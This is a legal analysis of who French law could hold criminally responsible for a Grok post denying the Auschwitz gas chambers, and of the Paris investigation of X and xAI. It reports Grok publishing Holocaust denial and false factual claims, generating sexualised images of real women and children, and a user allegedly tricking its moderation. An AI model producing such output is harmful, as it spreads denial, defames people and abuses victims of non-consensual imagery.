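These decisions all concern people, and their reasoning does not apply equally well to a chatbot. *Garaudy* relies heavily on deniers' aims, and xAI could argue that it had no wish to rehabilitate the Nazis. The Conseil constitutionnel's reasoning is easier to apply because it depends on the harm the statement does, and readers of the thread saw the same false claim whoever or whatever wrote it. xAI would therefore have a stronger case using the lack of a human author to dispute intent than to challenge the law itself.

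### Plans to change the article

Recent attempts to rewrite Article 24 bis have revived the free-speech objection. In January 2026 the lawyers' union SAF (2026) warned that Yadan's bill risked censoring historical debate. It also objected that part of the change applied only to the crimes tried at Nuremberg, and so would widen the existing gap in how the law treats victims of those crimes and victims of other atrocities.

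In July the government introduced its own bill, *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (Lecornu, 2026), which would replace "disputed" with "denied, minimised or trivialised in an outrageous manner", words that parliament used in 2017 for other crimes. The bill would also write the 2020 Vel d'Hiv ruling into the article, let courts bar offenders from elected office for up to five years, and make companies criminally liable for denial. The Senate is due to debate it on 14 December 2026, according to Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme* (2026).

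Prosecutors could not use the new rules against the companies over the November 2025 post, because harsher criminal laws apply only to acts committed after they come into force. French defendants benefit from a milder law that passes while their case is pending, but the new definition would probably not help the companies, since a claim that the cyanide traces rule out repeated gassings is a denial under either wording.

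## Who can be held responsible for a chatbot's words

Grok cannot stand trial, so prosecutors need a person or company that French law holds responsible for the post. The candidates are the user who asked the question, xAI, X, Musk and Yaccarino. Under French press law, a court starts with whoever was in charge of publishing the words, rather than with whoever wrote them, as it would in most criminal cases.

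### The order of liability for publications

Article 42 of the Press Law, as Legifrance reproduced it in February 2018, treats the publication director or publisher as the main offender. If there is neither, the main offender is the author, then the printer, and finally whoever sold, distributed or put up the text. Lawyers call this a "cascade" because liability passes to the next person only when there is nobody in the position above. If the director is on trial, the author stands trial as an accomplice.

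Article 93-3 of *Loi n°82-652 du 29 juillet 1982 sur la communication audiovisuelle*, a broadcasting law, sets the order in which people can be held responsible for content on the internet. The publication director comes first, the author second and the "producer" third. Parliament wrote this order for radio and television in 1985 and extended it to the internet in 2004, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2011-164 QPC du 16 septembre 2011*.

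The cascade is meant to protect the victims of anonymous articles. A newspaper has to print its director's name, so a victim always knows whom to pursue. The director is automatically liable, on the reasoning that he approved the text by publishing it.

The offence requires awareness of the denial, and there is no sign that anyone read Grok's post before it appeared. A legal presumption that a director had approved the post would help prosecutors a great deal, because they would not have to prove what he knew.

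But the presumption is weaker online, where a director is liable only for a message that existed in fixed form before it reached the public. The Conseil constitutionnel explains that this condition comes from broadcasting, where it excludes live speech. A radio station's director, for example, is not liable for what a listener says live on air. An internet forum that publishes messages immediately, without a moderator checking them first, also counts as live.

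Grok's replies could count as either recorded or live speech. The system finishes a reply before posting it, so the text first exists on computers that xAI controls, like a recorded programme. The defence could answer that replies go out within seconds, before any employee can stop them. The prosecution probably has the better argument. Live speech is exempt because a director cannot control what a stranger is about to say, but xAI can put an automatic check between writing and publishing, and in July 2025 it announced that it was doing so.

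Article 93-3 also protects directors from liability for users' posts. A director is not the main offender if a user posted the message in a clearly marked space for users' contributions and the director did not know about it before it went online. The same protection applies if the director removed the message promptly after learning of it. X's director could rely on this defence for the user's question, but could hardly do so for the answer, which came from the group's own system.

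In *Radio France v France* (2004), a defamation case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the presumption against directors because the presumption makes them check material before broadcasting it. French courts also let a director avoid liability by proving that the author acted in good faith. That defence depends on the author having beliefs, so it makes little sense for a chatbot.

### Whether companies can be convicted

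Prosecutors have asked the judges to place three companies under formal investigation, but French law appears to rule out convicting any of them of Holocaust denial. Under Article 121-2 of the criminal code, companies are normally liable for offences that their governing bodies or representatives commit on their behalf. Article 43-1 of the Press Law makes an exception for offences covered by the cascade, and Article 93-4 of the 1982 law makes the same exception online. Parliament added both exceptions in March 2004.

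The available versions of the Press Law and the broadcasting law date from 2018 and 2009, but later evidence suggests that the exclusion still applies. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-865 QPC du 19 novembre 2020* (2020) describes press offences as the main exception to companies' criminal liability. The government's bill of July 2026 would make companies liable for denial, a change that would be unnecessary if they already were.

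The prosecutors' request still makes sense, because some of the other suspected offences, such as fraudulently extracting data, are not press offences. X was also a target before Grok wrote the post. In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office said it was investigating both X as a company and individuals.

*Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), a commentary by the French law firm DDG, describes the investigation as examining whether X's failures could make both the company and its senior executives criminally liable. That may be right for the investigation as a whole, but only the executives could be criminally liable for Holocaust denial.

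The companies could still face other court orders. Under Article 50-1 of the Press Law, in the 2018 version, a judge in urgent proceedings can stop an online service if messages that deny crimes against humanity cause a manifestly unlawful disturbance. Prosecutors or anyone with a legitimate interest can request this without a conviction. However, stopping a whole network over one reply would be drastic, and the reply is no longer online.

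### The user who asked

The user's question was public and contained the false claim, so it could itself be an offence. French courts treat insinuation as a form of disputing the Holocaust, and the user's intent would be easier to prove than anyone else's. The account spreads antisemitic claims and praises Hitler, so it is hard to believe the user sincerely wanted information about disinfection.

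The user would be harder to convict for Grok's reply. Prosecutors would have to treat the chatbot as a tool the user used to publish a denial. They could argue that anyone who asks Grok such a question in a denier's thread wants it to agree. But the user did not choose the arguments about ventilation and cyanide, and could not count on getting them, since Grok often contradicts the people who tag it.

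xAI has blamed a user in a very different case. On 14 July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man in a Texas federal court over sexual images of children, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports. The man was already facing criminal charges for the sexual exploitation of minors. xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false identities and wrote prompts designed to trick Grok's moderation systems into turning ordinary photographs into explicit images. According to Clubic, it was the first time the company had sued one of its own users.

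If xAI's account is true, the man in the Texas case worked hard to get around the safeguards. As far as is known, the user on 17 November only tagged Grok and asked a question, which is how xAI intends people to use the account. Blaming users for defeating Grok's protections therefore does little to help xAI in the French case. The Texas case is also a civil suit under American law, and even if xAI wins, the developer could be liable as well as the user.

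Prosecutors have not asked the judges to place any user under formal investigation. If their May 2026 request specified only Grok's reply, the one-year limit for bringing a charge over the user's question probably ran out in November 2026. They would also need to identify the person behind the account, which might require data held by X.

### A text without a human author

Grok has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, owe damages or commit a crime. Treating it as the offender would leave the post unpunished, because a court could not find that Grok intended anything and would have nobody to fine or imprison.

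Under the online cascade, someone can still be held responsible for a post that has no author. If a court found that the publication director was not liable and that the post had no author in law, it could turn to the producer. The rule was presumably written for authors who were anonymous or out of reach, but its wording also seems to cover a text that no human wrote.

The 1982 law does not define "producer". The Cour de cassation held in 2010 that a producer is the person who took the initiative of creating an online service for exchanging opinions on topics chosen in advance. Someone who decided to give Grok a public account fits the part about taking the initiative better than the part about topics chosen in advance, since users can tag Grok about anything.

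Under French law, a producer, such as the owner of a Facebook page, can be liable for words he did not write. French courts convicted a politician on this basis for leaving other people's hateful comments about Muslims on his public Facebook page, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the conviction in 2023. Such a case depends on what the page's owner did about the comments, so how long the Auschwitz post stayed online could matter.

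The Conseil constitutionnel limited this route in 2011, in the case of a man whose site carried messages from internet users. It found that the law, as it stood, could presume someone guilty of other people's acts without considering what he did once he knew about them. It therefore ruled that the person who creates or runs a site cannot be liable as producer solely because of a user's message that he did not know about before it went online.

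Someone at xAI would argue that the same principle protects them, since they did not know about Grok's reply either. The presumption of innocence applies whether a stranger or a program wrote the text. Prosecutors could answer that the decision protects people from liability for what others do, whereas xAI designed the system that wrote this message and chose to let it publish without review. That is a good reason to hold a developer responsible, but it suggests negligence more than the awareness that the offence of Holocaust denial requires.

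### xAI and the Campact order

xAI built Grok and operates the account that published the post. A German court had already held it responsible for a false statement by Grok eight weeks earlier.

On 6 August 2025 Grok answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaigning group Campact, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Grok cited the television news programme *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and asked the Hamburg regional court for an injunction.

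The court granted it on 23 September, without a hearing because the matter was urgent and the post was still online. In its order, LG Hamburg (2025) gave three reasons that could apply to almost any of Grok's public replies:

- Users of X do not stop reading a statement as a factual claim because an AI wrote it.

- Grok describes its own answers as based on facts, so users will give them particular weight.

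- The operator of the account must answer for them, and by presenting them on the account it has at least made them its own.

The published order does not name the company, but heise online's *LG Hamburg* and *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, both identify it as xAI. Each further violation could cost the company up to €250,000.

In both the Hamburg and Auschwitz posts, Grok's account replied to a user in public, stated something false as fact and claimed to have support for it. If a French court followed the Hamburg court's reasoning, xAI could not dismiss the Auschwitz post as machine output for which nobody is responsible. Prosecutors could also use the Hamburg case to show that xAI knew Grok could publish false statements and had reason to expect courts to hold the company responsible.

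The order is much weaker as a precedent for a criminal conviction. It is an interim civil ruling, and a German court can ban a false statement without finding anyone at fault. xAI had to show that the claim about Campact was true but, according to LG Hamburg, offered nothing to support it, so the judges never had to weigh a serious defence. They also did not have to identify a guilty individual, because it was enough that a company operated the account.

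In France, prosecutors would have to find a person responsible for the post. An engineer who wrote Grok's instructions is not its author in any ordinary sense, because nobody at xAI chose its words. The most natural candidate is the publication director, whom every online service must have under Article 93-2 of *Loi n°82-652 du 29 juillet 1982 sur la communication audiovisuelle*. If a company provides the service, the director is its chair, manager or legal representative, depending on the type of company. A court would first have to treat Grok's account as a separate service from the rest of X. The Facebook case suggests that this is possible, since French courts treated a single page on someone else's network as a separate service.

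### X as publisher or host

X would prefer a court to see it as a host, a service that stores what others post. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a host is not liable for material stored at a user's request if it does not know the material is illegal, or if it removes the material promptly after finding out. This exemption comes from Article 14 of the EU's e-commerce directive, which *Le point sur … la responsabilité de l'hébergeur*, by the lawyer Etienne Wery (2026), quotes in full. The exemption does not apply if the user acts under the host's authority or control.

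For an ordinary post, the exemption works well. Millions of people write on X, and the company cannot read every post before it appears. If X were liable for every illegal sentence from the moment of publication, it would have to check all posts in advance or shut down.

A host is protected because the illegal material came from someone else. Text from Grok does not fit this arrangement, because it came from the same group of companies as the host, X. The person who used the service on 17 November supplied only a question. X passed the thread to Grok, a chatbot built into its own network, and Grok wrote the claims about cyanide in its answer.

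X could reply that Grok's account belongs to xAI, a separate company and therefore a user like any other. It could add that X Corp. does not control xAI, because the same parent company controls both. A narrow reading of the exclusion for users under the host's control might not cover a sister company. A court would have to decide whether to treat the two companies as separate even though they share an owner and a product.

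The case law also requires a host to be neutral. In *Google France*, the EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption to activity that is "purely technical, automatic and passive", in which the provider neither knows nor controls what it stores (Wery, 2026, *Les réseaux sociaux peuvent-ils encore prétendre être des « hébergeurs » ?*). The fact that Grok replies automatically does not help X much, because the court had in mind a service that automatically handles other people's material, and Grok composes the material itself.

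French courts apply the neutrality test strictly. *La Cour de cassation restreint la notion d'hébergeur* (Wery, 2022) describes a case in which the Cour de cassation refused to treat a football ticket resale site as a host because it helped sellers by improving the presentation of their tickets and promoting the sales. Writing a post is a much more active role than improving the presentation of a seller's tickets. X can still object that xAI wrote the post, so the ticket case helps prosecutors only if the court considers the two companies together.

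Wery argues more broadly that social networks are becoming difficult to defend as hosts at all, because their algorithms choose what each visitor sees in order to keep people watching and sell advertising. If courts agreed, X would lose the exemption for ordinary users' posts as well. The case over the Auschwitz post does not require such a large change in the law, because the objection there is to who wrote the text, not how X ranked it.

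Even if X was a host, it may have lost its protection by leaving the post up after the Auschwitz museum publicly objected. The Conseil constitutionnel ruled in 2004 that when a third party objects to material, the host is liable for leaving it up only if it is manifestly illegal or a judge has ordered its removal. Few statements are more clearly illegal under French law than a denial of the gas chambers. But the museum addressed its message to Grok, and prosecutors would have to show that someone at X knew about the post and how long that person took to act.

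If X lost the exemption, prosecutors would still have to prove the French offence against a particular person, because the exemption protects a host from liability that would otherwise exist under national law. A ruling that X was the publisher would mainly help them by letting them pursue its publication director.

In August 2026, reports circulated that French magistrates wanted to challenge X's status as a host. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026), an article on an Apple news site, describes a plan to treat X as co-author of offences in its users' posts, which could in theory lead to heavier penalties or even to blocking X in France. The article cites unnamed press reports and describes the plan in the conditional. No statement from the prosecutors or judges confirms the plan, so it is best treated as a rumour. Treating X as a co-author of Holocaust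 denial would also conflict with the rule that companies cannot be convicted of press offences.

### Musk and Yaccarino

The companies appear to be immune from conviction for denial, so prosecutors need individual defendants. DDG reports that they summoned Musk as an executive "de jure or de facto", meaning that he held the position formally or exercised its powers in practice. The firm says executives can be personally liable in France when an offence results from decisions, omissions or organisational failures within their control.

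Musk controlled both companies and personally helped shape Grok. He asked X's users for training material and tried to correct the chatbot's behaviour through its system prompt. He would therefore have difficulty claiming to be a distant shareholder who knew nothing about how Grok worked.

Musk's ownership would matter more if X were a newspaper. Under Article 6 of the Press Law (Legifrance's 2018 text), a person who holds most of the shares or votes in a newspaper's publishing company is automatically the newspaper's publication director. The 1982 law has no such rule for online services and assigns the role to the company's chair, manager or legal representative. Prosecutors therefore need to establish what position Musk held in each company on 17 November 2025, or persuade a court that running a company in practice is enough.

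The Cour de cassation accepted a similar argument about company liability in 2016. It held, as the Conseil constitutionnel notes, that a company could be criminally liable for an offence committed by someone who managed it without formally holding the post. The ruling does not establish that an unofficial manager counts as a publication director.

Prosecutors could instead accuse Musk of complicity. Article 121-7 of the criminal code defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence, or who provokes it or gives instructions for it. Both the Press Law and the 1982 law allow prosecutors to use this article alongside the cascade. Complicity would be hard to prove, because encouraging a chatbot to be politically incorrect is not the same as knowingly helping it to deny the gas chambers. French courts also generally require a positive act, so failing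 to supervise Grok would not normally be enough.

The case against Yaccarino over this post is weaker still. She was chief executive of X when Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust in May 2025, so prosecutors could argue that she knew the risk and kept the chatbot on the network. But she left in July, so in November she could no longer be X's publication director and could neither prevent nor remove the post. To convict her as an accomplice, a court would have to find that she had knowingly contributed months earlier to an offence that nobody had yet planned. She may well be in the case because of the other suspected offences.

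### "Facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok"

The prosecutors did not settle on any of these routes in their statement of May 2026. They listed the offence as "contestation de crime contre l'humanité, facilitée par l'intelligence artificielle Grok" (disputing a crime against humanity, facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok). Article 121-7 uses the same French verb, "facilitate", to define an accomplice. But Grok cannot be an accomplice, because an accomplice has to be a person who acts knowingly.

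Elsewhere in the list, Beccuau used the word "complicity" for the offence involving child sexual abuse images, but not for Holocaust denial. In the entry on sexual deepfakes, she referred to content "generated by algorithmic processing". She could have described the denial as generated by Grok too, but she wrote "facilitated" instead.

One possible reading is that the user committed the offence and Grok helped. The offender would then be a human whose intent would be comparatively easy to prove, and someone at xAI could be the accomplice who supplied the means. However, Grok replied after the user had published the question, and help given after an offence does not normally count as complicity unless the parties agreed on it beforehand. Prosecutors would therefore have to argue that the user's offence was Grok's reply itself.

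Prosecutors may also have meant Holocaust denial on X more generally. The judicial investigation concerns how the platform functions, and DDG said this part of the earlier inquiry was about the circulation of denialist content and whether X's moderation was adequate. On this reading, Grok made denial easier to publish and spread, and the post of 17 November is the best-known example. That would explain the word "facilitated" well, but a court cannot convict someone of a press offence just for running a network on which denial is common, because it needs particular statements and someone responsible for each of them.

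If prosecutors regard an executive as the publication director or producer, Grok is the tool that person used to publish the post. This theory fits the French order of liability best and does not require finding the user. But it makes the word "facilitated" unnecessary, because the executive would be the main offender. The prosecutors may therefore not have chosen a theory by May 2026, or they may have wanted wording that left the choice to the investigating judges.

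## From complaint to investigating judges, and the objections of X and the United States

### The investigation the post joined

Most French criminal cases begin with a preliminary investigation (*enquête préliminaire*), in which police or gendarmes gather evidence under a prosecutor's direction. No judge leads it, and suspects see little of the file. The investigation of X had been at this stage for ten months when Grok published the post.

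Two reports led to the investigation. One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament for President Emmanuel Macron's party who works on technology policy. According to Hendrix, Bothorel complained that X was showing its users a narrower range of opinions, that the company's reasons for changing its algorithm were unclear, and that Musk was personally intervening in how the network was run. The other came from a director of cybersecurity in the French public administration, who said that a major change to the algorithm had produced a surge of hateful content and was meant to skew democratic debate in France.

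Prosecutors spent six months on checks, with help from French researchers and several public institutions, before they gave the case to the gendarmerie. In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office named two suspected offences, both as an organised group: altering the operation of a computer system and fraudulently extracting data from one. Under French law, acting as an organised group is an aggravating circumstance that raises the maximum sentence and gives investigators stronger powers.

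Parliament wrote these offences mainly with hackers in mind, so using them against a company that allegedly altered its own algorithm is a bold step. Neither offence punishes political bias, so even if prosecutors showed that X favoured some opinions over others, they would still have to prove a computer crime.

Later that month, X denied the allegations, called the investigation "politically motivated" and accused prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. It also called Bothorel's accusation of foreign interference completely false. According to X, the authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm, which chooses the posts each user sees, and for real-time data on all users' posts. X had refused, and presented its refusal as a defence of its users' data. It also questioned the motives of the researchers who were to examine the algorithm. Bothorel asked in reply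 whether the company thought it was above French, European and even American law.

The objection about user data has some merit. Most posts on X are public, but a live feed of all of them would cover millions of people with no connection to the case. The same objection is a weaker reason to withhold the algorithm, because investigators can hardly test a claim about how a program works without examining the program.

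### How the post entered the case

On 19 November 2025, ministers Roland Lescure (economy), Anne Le Hénanff (digital affairs) and Aurore Bergé (equality) reported the post to the Paris prosecutors. They used Article 40 of the code of criminal procedure, which requires public officials who learn of an offence through their work to inform the prosecutor. The prosecutor does not have to bring charges after such a report.

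The government also referred the post to Pharos, a police platform that collects reports of illegal material online. Pharos can ask a network to remove such material, which a criminal investigation does not do by itself. The post disappeared that night or the next day, though nobody has established that the referral was the reason. The ministers also alerted the regulator Arcom, which has powers under the EU's rules for platforms.

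LDH and SOS Racisme then filed their criminal complaint. LDH's president, Nathalie Tehio, called the complaint unusual because a chatbot had written the post, which raised the question of what material it had been trained on. In France anyone can file a complaint, and prosecutors decide what to do with it. A complainant who later joins the case as a civil party (*partie civile*) can then consult the file through a lawyer and ask the investigating judge to take particular steps.

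By 19 November, before the two groups announced their complaint, prosecutors had added the post to the existing investigation. They had also promised to examine how the AI works, a technical inquiry that an ordinary denial case does not need.

Combining the cases was practical, since the cybercrime section and the gendarmes were already investigating X. But it also brought the post into an investigation that the company had been calling political for four months. A separate case about a single reply, whose text was public, would have been harder to dismiss as political.

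### The sexual deepfakes

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok generated many sexualised images of real women and children at the request of X users. French lawmakers complained, and on 2 January prosecutors confirmed that they would investigate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* lists this as the second expansion of the case in two months.

X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing. Hendrix writes that later checks found the restrictions did not fully work. The New York Times found that millions of apparently non-consensual sexualised images had circulated on X.

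The deepfakes made the case far more serious for the suspects by adding suspected complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, an offence with much heavier penalties than Holocaust denial. They have also overshadowed the post. Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) covers both, but its headline mentions only the images.

Grok produced both the images and the post in answer to users, and both were apparently illegal and appeared on X. Prosecutors could use this similarity to argue that the companies released a product without adequate safeguards. It would be weaker evidence of denial, which requires awareness of a particular statement. The deepfake scandal also came after the post, so it cannot show what anyone knew in November.

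On 17 March 2026 the cybercrime section sent two reports to the United States, one to the Department of Justice and one to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Between Prosecution and Federal Juries* credits the story to Le Monde. The prosecutors suspected that someone had deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before SpaceX's stock-market listing, planned for June. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) reported that they also said X was "clearly losing momentum" at the time.

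This is a weak part of the prosecutors' account, at least as they have presented it in public. A scandal over sexual images of children is an odd way to attract investors, and the prosecutors published no evidence that anyone planned it. They did not include market manipulation among the offences they later listed, but they had already put the theory to the same American department whose help they needed.

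### The search of 3 February

The gendarmerie's cyber unit searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. According to the law firm DDG, the search aimed to secure data on content moderation, technical information on the recommendation and ranking algorithms, material linked to Grok, and internal documents about governance and decisions. DDG's list is not an official inventory.

The documents about decisions could be the most useful for investigating the Auschwitz post, since prosecutors have to find a person responsible. But xAI develops Grok mainly in the United States, so X's Paris office may have held little about why the chatbot wrote a particular reply.

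Combining the cases also let prosecutors search X's offices without the company's consent. During a preliminary investigation, French law allows such a search only for offences with a longer maximum sentence than the one year for Holocaust denial, so prosecutors could not have done it over the post alone. The computer offences or the images of children gave them grounds to search, and anything they found about Grok could then help with the rest of the case.

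Europol's role is less clear. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency was supporting the French authorities but did not elaborate (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*).

X's French lawyer, Kami Haeri, at first declined to comment. By the afternoon, X had posted a statement that called the raid "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and denied any wrongdoing. *Musk Snubs French Authorities* (Uren, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the investigation "distorts French law, circumvents due process, and endangers free speech". Musk called it a political attack.

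The prosecutors helped X's complaint about staging by announcing the search on X in the same message that said they were leaving the network and invited followers to join them on other platforms. Prosecutors have good reason not to depend on a suspect's network for announcements, but they could have chosen a different day to leave.

French courts can test the complaint about due process. Once a suspect is under formal investigation, the defence can see the file and ask the court of appeal to annul a search that broke the rules. X's executives are trying to avoid that status, but it would let them challenge the raid.

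### The missed interviews

On the day of the search, prosecutors also summoned Musk and Yaccarino to voluntary interviews (*auditions libres*) on 20 April. In these interviews, investigators question suspects without arresting them, and the suspects can leave at any time. Prosecutors summoned X employees as witnesses for the same week. The Paris prosecutor's office described its approach at this stage as "constructive" and said it aimed to make X comply with French law in France.

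Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended, and news agencies disagree about whether they had to. *Elon Musk does not appear at hearing in French prosecutors' X probe* (Jabkhiro and Patton, 2026) calls attendance mandatory but explains that the authorities could not compel it at that stage. *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (Bernama, 2026), a dpa report, says the two had no obligation to attend. This mattered little in practice, because French police could not bring Musk in from the United States. If he had been in France, prosecutors could have responded to his absence by ordering police custody, which lets officers hold and question a suspect.

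Lawyers could reasonably have advised Musk either way on attending the interview. Julia Bombardier, a French criminal defence lawyer, told Reuters that it is better to justify a refusal and avoid seeming to obstruct the investigation, for example by sending representatives to answer questions. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, saw no reason for Musk to answer uncomfortable questions and risk arrest when the interview was voluntary. Staying away was safer for Musk, but the companies lost an opportunity to give their account of the post, including who deleted it and when.

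Uren and others compare Musk's position with that of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram. The same cybercrime section led the investigation in which French police arrested Durov at Le Bourget airport near Paris in August 2024. Judges placed him under formal investigation over alleged crimes on the app and did not let him leave the country for more than six months. He and Telegram deny wrongdoing. On the morning of Musk's interview, Durov, who is hardly a neutral observer, wrote on X that France was using criminal investigations to suppress free speech and privacy. His case shows that a technology executive who travels to France can risk being arrested and kept in the country.

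Uren doubts that Musk would have been treated as Durov was. Durov is a French citizen, while Musk is American and has his government's support. Uren also considers the companies' conduct very different, because Telegram was notorious for ignoring the authorities while criminal markets flourished on it, whereas X enforces rules, though imperfectly.

### The American refusal

French investigators normally ask the American authorities to obtain evidence from a company in California or Texas, because they cannot simply order the company to hand over its records. This procedure is called mutual legal assistance. Two days before the interviews, The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had refused to help.

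The Journal had seen a two-page letter in which the department's Office of International Affairs rejected several French requests, including one to compel interviews with Musk and other X executives. Reuters dates the letter to Friday 17 April, while Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) gives 18 April.

The department objected that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment of the US Constitution, which protects free speech. It also called the case "politically charged" and accused France of trying to draw the United States into "wrongfully regulating through prosecution" a social network's business. Musk shared the Journal's article and commented, "Indeed, this needs to stop."

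The prosecutors told Reuters that they had no knowledge of the letter. They may well not have seen it, since, according to Brussels Signal, the department had written to the justice ministry. The prosecutors also pointed out that France's constitution protects its courts from political control (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*).

The First Amendment restrains only American authorities, so it does not determine what people may publish in France. It does explain why the Justice Department would not want to help with the investigation of the Auschwitz post. Holocaust denial is false but lawful in the United States, so American officials would be gathering evidence to punish speech that their own constitution protects.

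The same reasoning does not apply to the rest of the case. Distributing sexual images of children is a serious crime in the United States too, and the First Amendment does not protect it. Fraudulently extracting data is not a form of opinion either. The quoted passages of the letter describe the whole investigation as an attack on speech. Investigating everything together made that easier, so the post may have made it harder for France to get help with the images.

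The charge of "regulating through prosecution" is harder for the French side to answer, because the prosecutors' own statements partly support it. They have repeatedly described the platform's compliance as a goal of the investigation, which is usually a regulator's goal, whereas criminal courts decide whether someone committed a particular offence. The prosecutors could reply that stopping further offences is a normal purpose of criminal law, and that a company doing business in France has to obey French law there.

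The evidence that politicians are directing the case is weaker. A member of Macron's party made one of the first reports and three ministers reported the post, but French prosecutors can ignore such reports. Since 2013, French law has barred the justice minister from giving prosecutors instructions in individual cases. But prosecutors are still part of a hierarchy under that minister, and the European Court of Human Rights has found them not independent enough of the government to act as judges over a suspect's detention. Their reply about judicial independence was therefore open to question in April, but it became stronger in May, when judges took over the case.

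### Nine suspected offences before the judges

Prosecutors opened the judicial investigation on 6 May 2026 with a formal document called a *réquisitoire introductif*, which sets out the suspected offences and the facts that the judges have to examine. Beccuau, the chief prosecutor, listed nine entries the next day:

- complicity in possessing sexual images of children and, as an organised group, in distributing them

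- collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means

- processing personal data without keeping it secure

- fraudulently extracting data from a computer system, as an organised group

- violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence

- falsifying the operation of a computer system, as an organised group

- publishing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented

- running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, as an organised group

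- disputing a crime against humanity, "facilitated by" Grok

The February list had seven entries. Prosecutors have since merged two on images of children into one and added the three on personal data and correspondence. The press statement does not explain what conduct prompted these additions, and none has an obvious connection to the Auschwitz post.

An investigating judge must look for evidence both for and against a suspect. The judge can investigate only the facts that prosecutors have submitted, but can place anyone connected with those facts under formal investigation, including people the prosecutors did not name. A manager at xAI who knew that Grok tended to deny the gas chambers could therefore become a suspect later.

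Prosecutors asked the judges to place the three companies, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. Before a judge decides, the suspect normally appears with a lawyer, hears the allegations and can respond. The prosecutors want the judges to summon all five to such a hearing. If any of them stays away, the prosecutors want the judges to issue a warrant that has the same effect as formal investigation, so that the case can continue, as it did after the first absence.

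English-language reports often call formal investigation "preliminary charges", which can make the case sound further advanced than it is. Bernama reported that formal proceedings had been opened against Musk, but prosecutors had only asked the judges to place him under formal investigation. The judges can refuse or instead make a suspect an assisted witness (*témoin assisté*), an intermediate status for people against whom the evidence is weaker. They can also decide differently for each suspect.

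A request from prosecutors does not set a precedent, although a summary in Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026) suggests that the case does so by giving AI output the same legal weight as human actions. If the judges send the charge of denial to trial, a court will first have to decide whether any person is responsible for Grok's reply.

Musk responded to the new stage with a series of attacks on the French judicial authorities, which AFP's *Musk rants at French prosecutors probing his X platform* (2026) calls a campaign. In her statement, Beccuau had already responded to the accusation that the case was political, stressing that it began with reports to the justice system and aimed to enforce the law and protect victims "both online and in real life" (Hendrix's translation).

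### What France can do without American help

The investigating judges already have some of the evidence. The post's text survives in screenshots, and Grok's account acknowledged the post in later replies. The judges also have whatever gendarmes took from X's Paris offices. They can question X's staff in France and appoint technical experts to study how Grok works.

Outside experts could ask Grok the same question many times and see how often it denies the gas chambers. But they would be testing a later version, with different instructions and probably a different filter. Even a perfect copy of the November version would show only what Grok tends to write, not what anyone at the company knew.

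xAI's records probably contain the evidence that could settle intent. France can ask the companies for these records directly, but X refused a similar request in 2025. The American refusal therefore hinders the denial charge more than some of the others. Prosecutors can prove that an illegal image appeared on X from the image itself, but they need internal records to connect the Auschwitz post to a person who had the necessary awareness.

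French judges have more power over suspects who travel. They can issue an arrest warrant for someone living abroad, and a European arrest warrant would extend it to the other EU countries, which could make it risky for Musk to visit Tesla's factory near Berlin. When prosecutors announced the judicial investigation, they had not sought to arrest or detain him, according to SarkariForms' *Elon Musk summoned to France to face criminal charges*, a repost of a report by Sam Schechner of The Wall Street Journal. But the same section of the prosecutors' office had obtained arrest warrants earlier in 2026 for executives of an Australian video website.

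Extradition from the United States is very unlikely, especially for Holocaust denial, which is legal there. Extradition treaties generally require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Offenses involving the images of children would meet that requirement, but the American government would still have to agree to extradite Musk, and it has refused even to help with an interview.

French criminal courts can also try and convict defendants who stay away, although someone who did not know about the trial can usually demand a new one. A prison sentence would then have little effect unless the person entered France or a country willing to hand them over. Fines against the companies would be easier to enforce because X does business in France. However, French law appears to exclude convicting a company of denial, so the companies could be fined only for the other offences.

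The United States has shown that it may retaliate over European regulation of online speech. Schechner reports that it has imposed visa restrictions on five people whom it called agents of a "global censorship-industrial complex". Schechner does not connect the restrictions to the Paris case, but French officials have to expect diplomatic consequences if they pursue Musk further.

### Brousse's book and the position in December 2026

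In her September 2026 book, *Cybercombattante* ("Cyber Fighter"), Johanna Brousse of the cybercrime section repeats the call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation and gives her account of the dispute with him. According to Noude, who drew on extracts released before publication, she also describes the pressure of such cases and writes that she has "much more to lose than to gain".

The book adds little legal weight to the request prosecutors had already made in May, and it may help the defence. French prosecutors are supposed to show restraint in public, and a prosecutor who presents an open case as her personal fight with a suspect makes it easier for him to allege bias.

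There is no confirmed report that the judges have granted or refused the prosecutors' request. Judicial investigations are confidential, so the judges may have summoned suspects, sent questions abroad or received material from the companies without announcing it.

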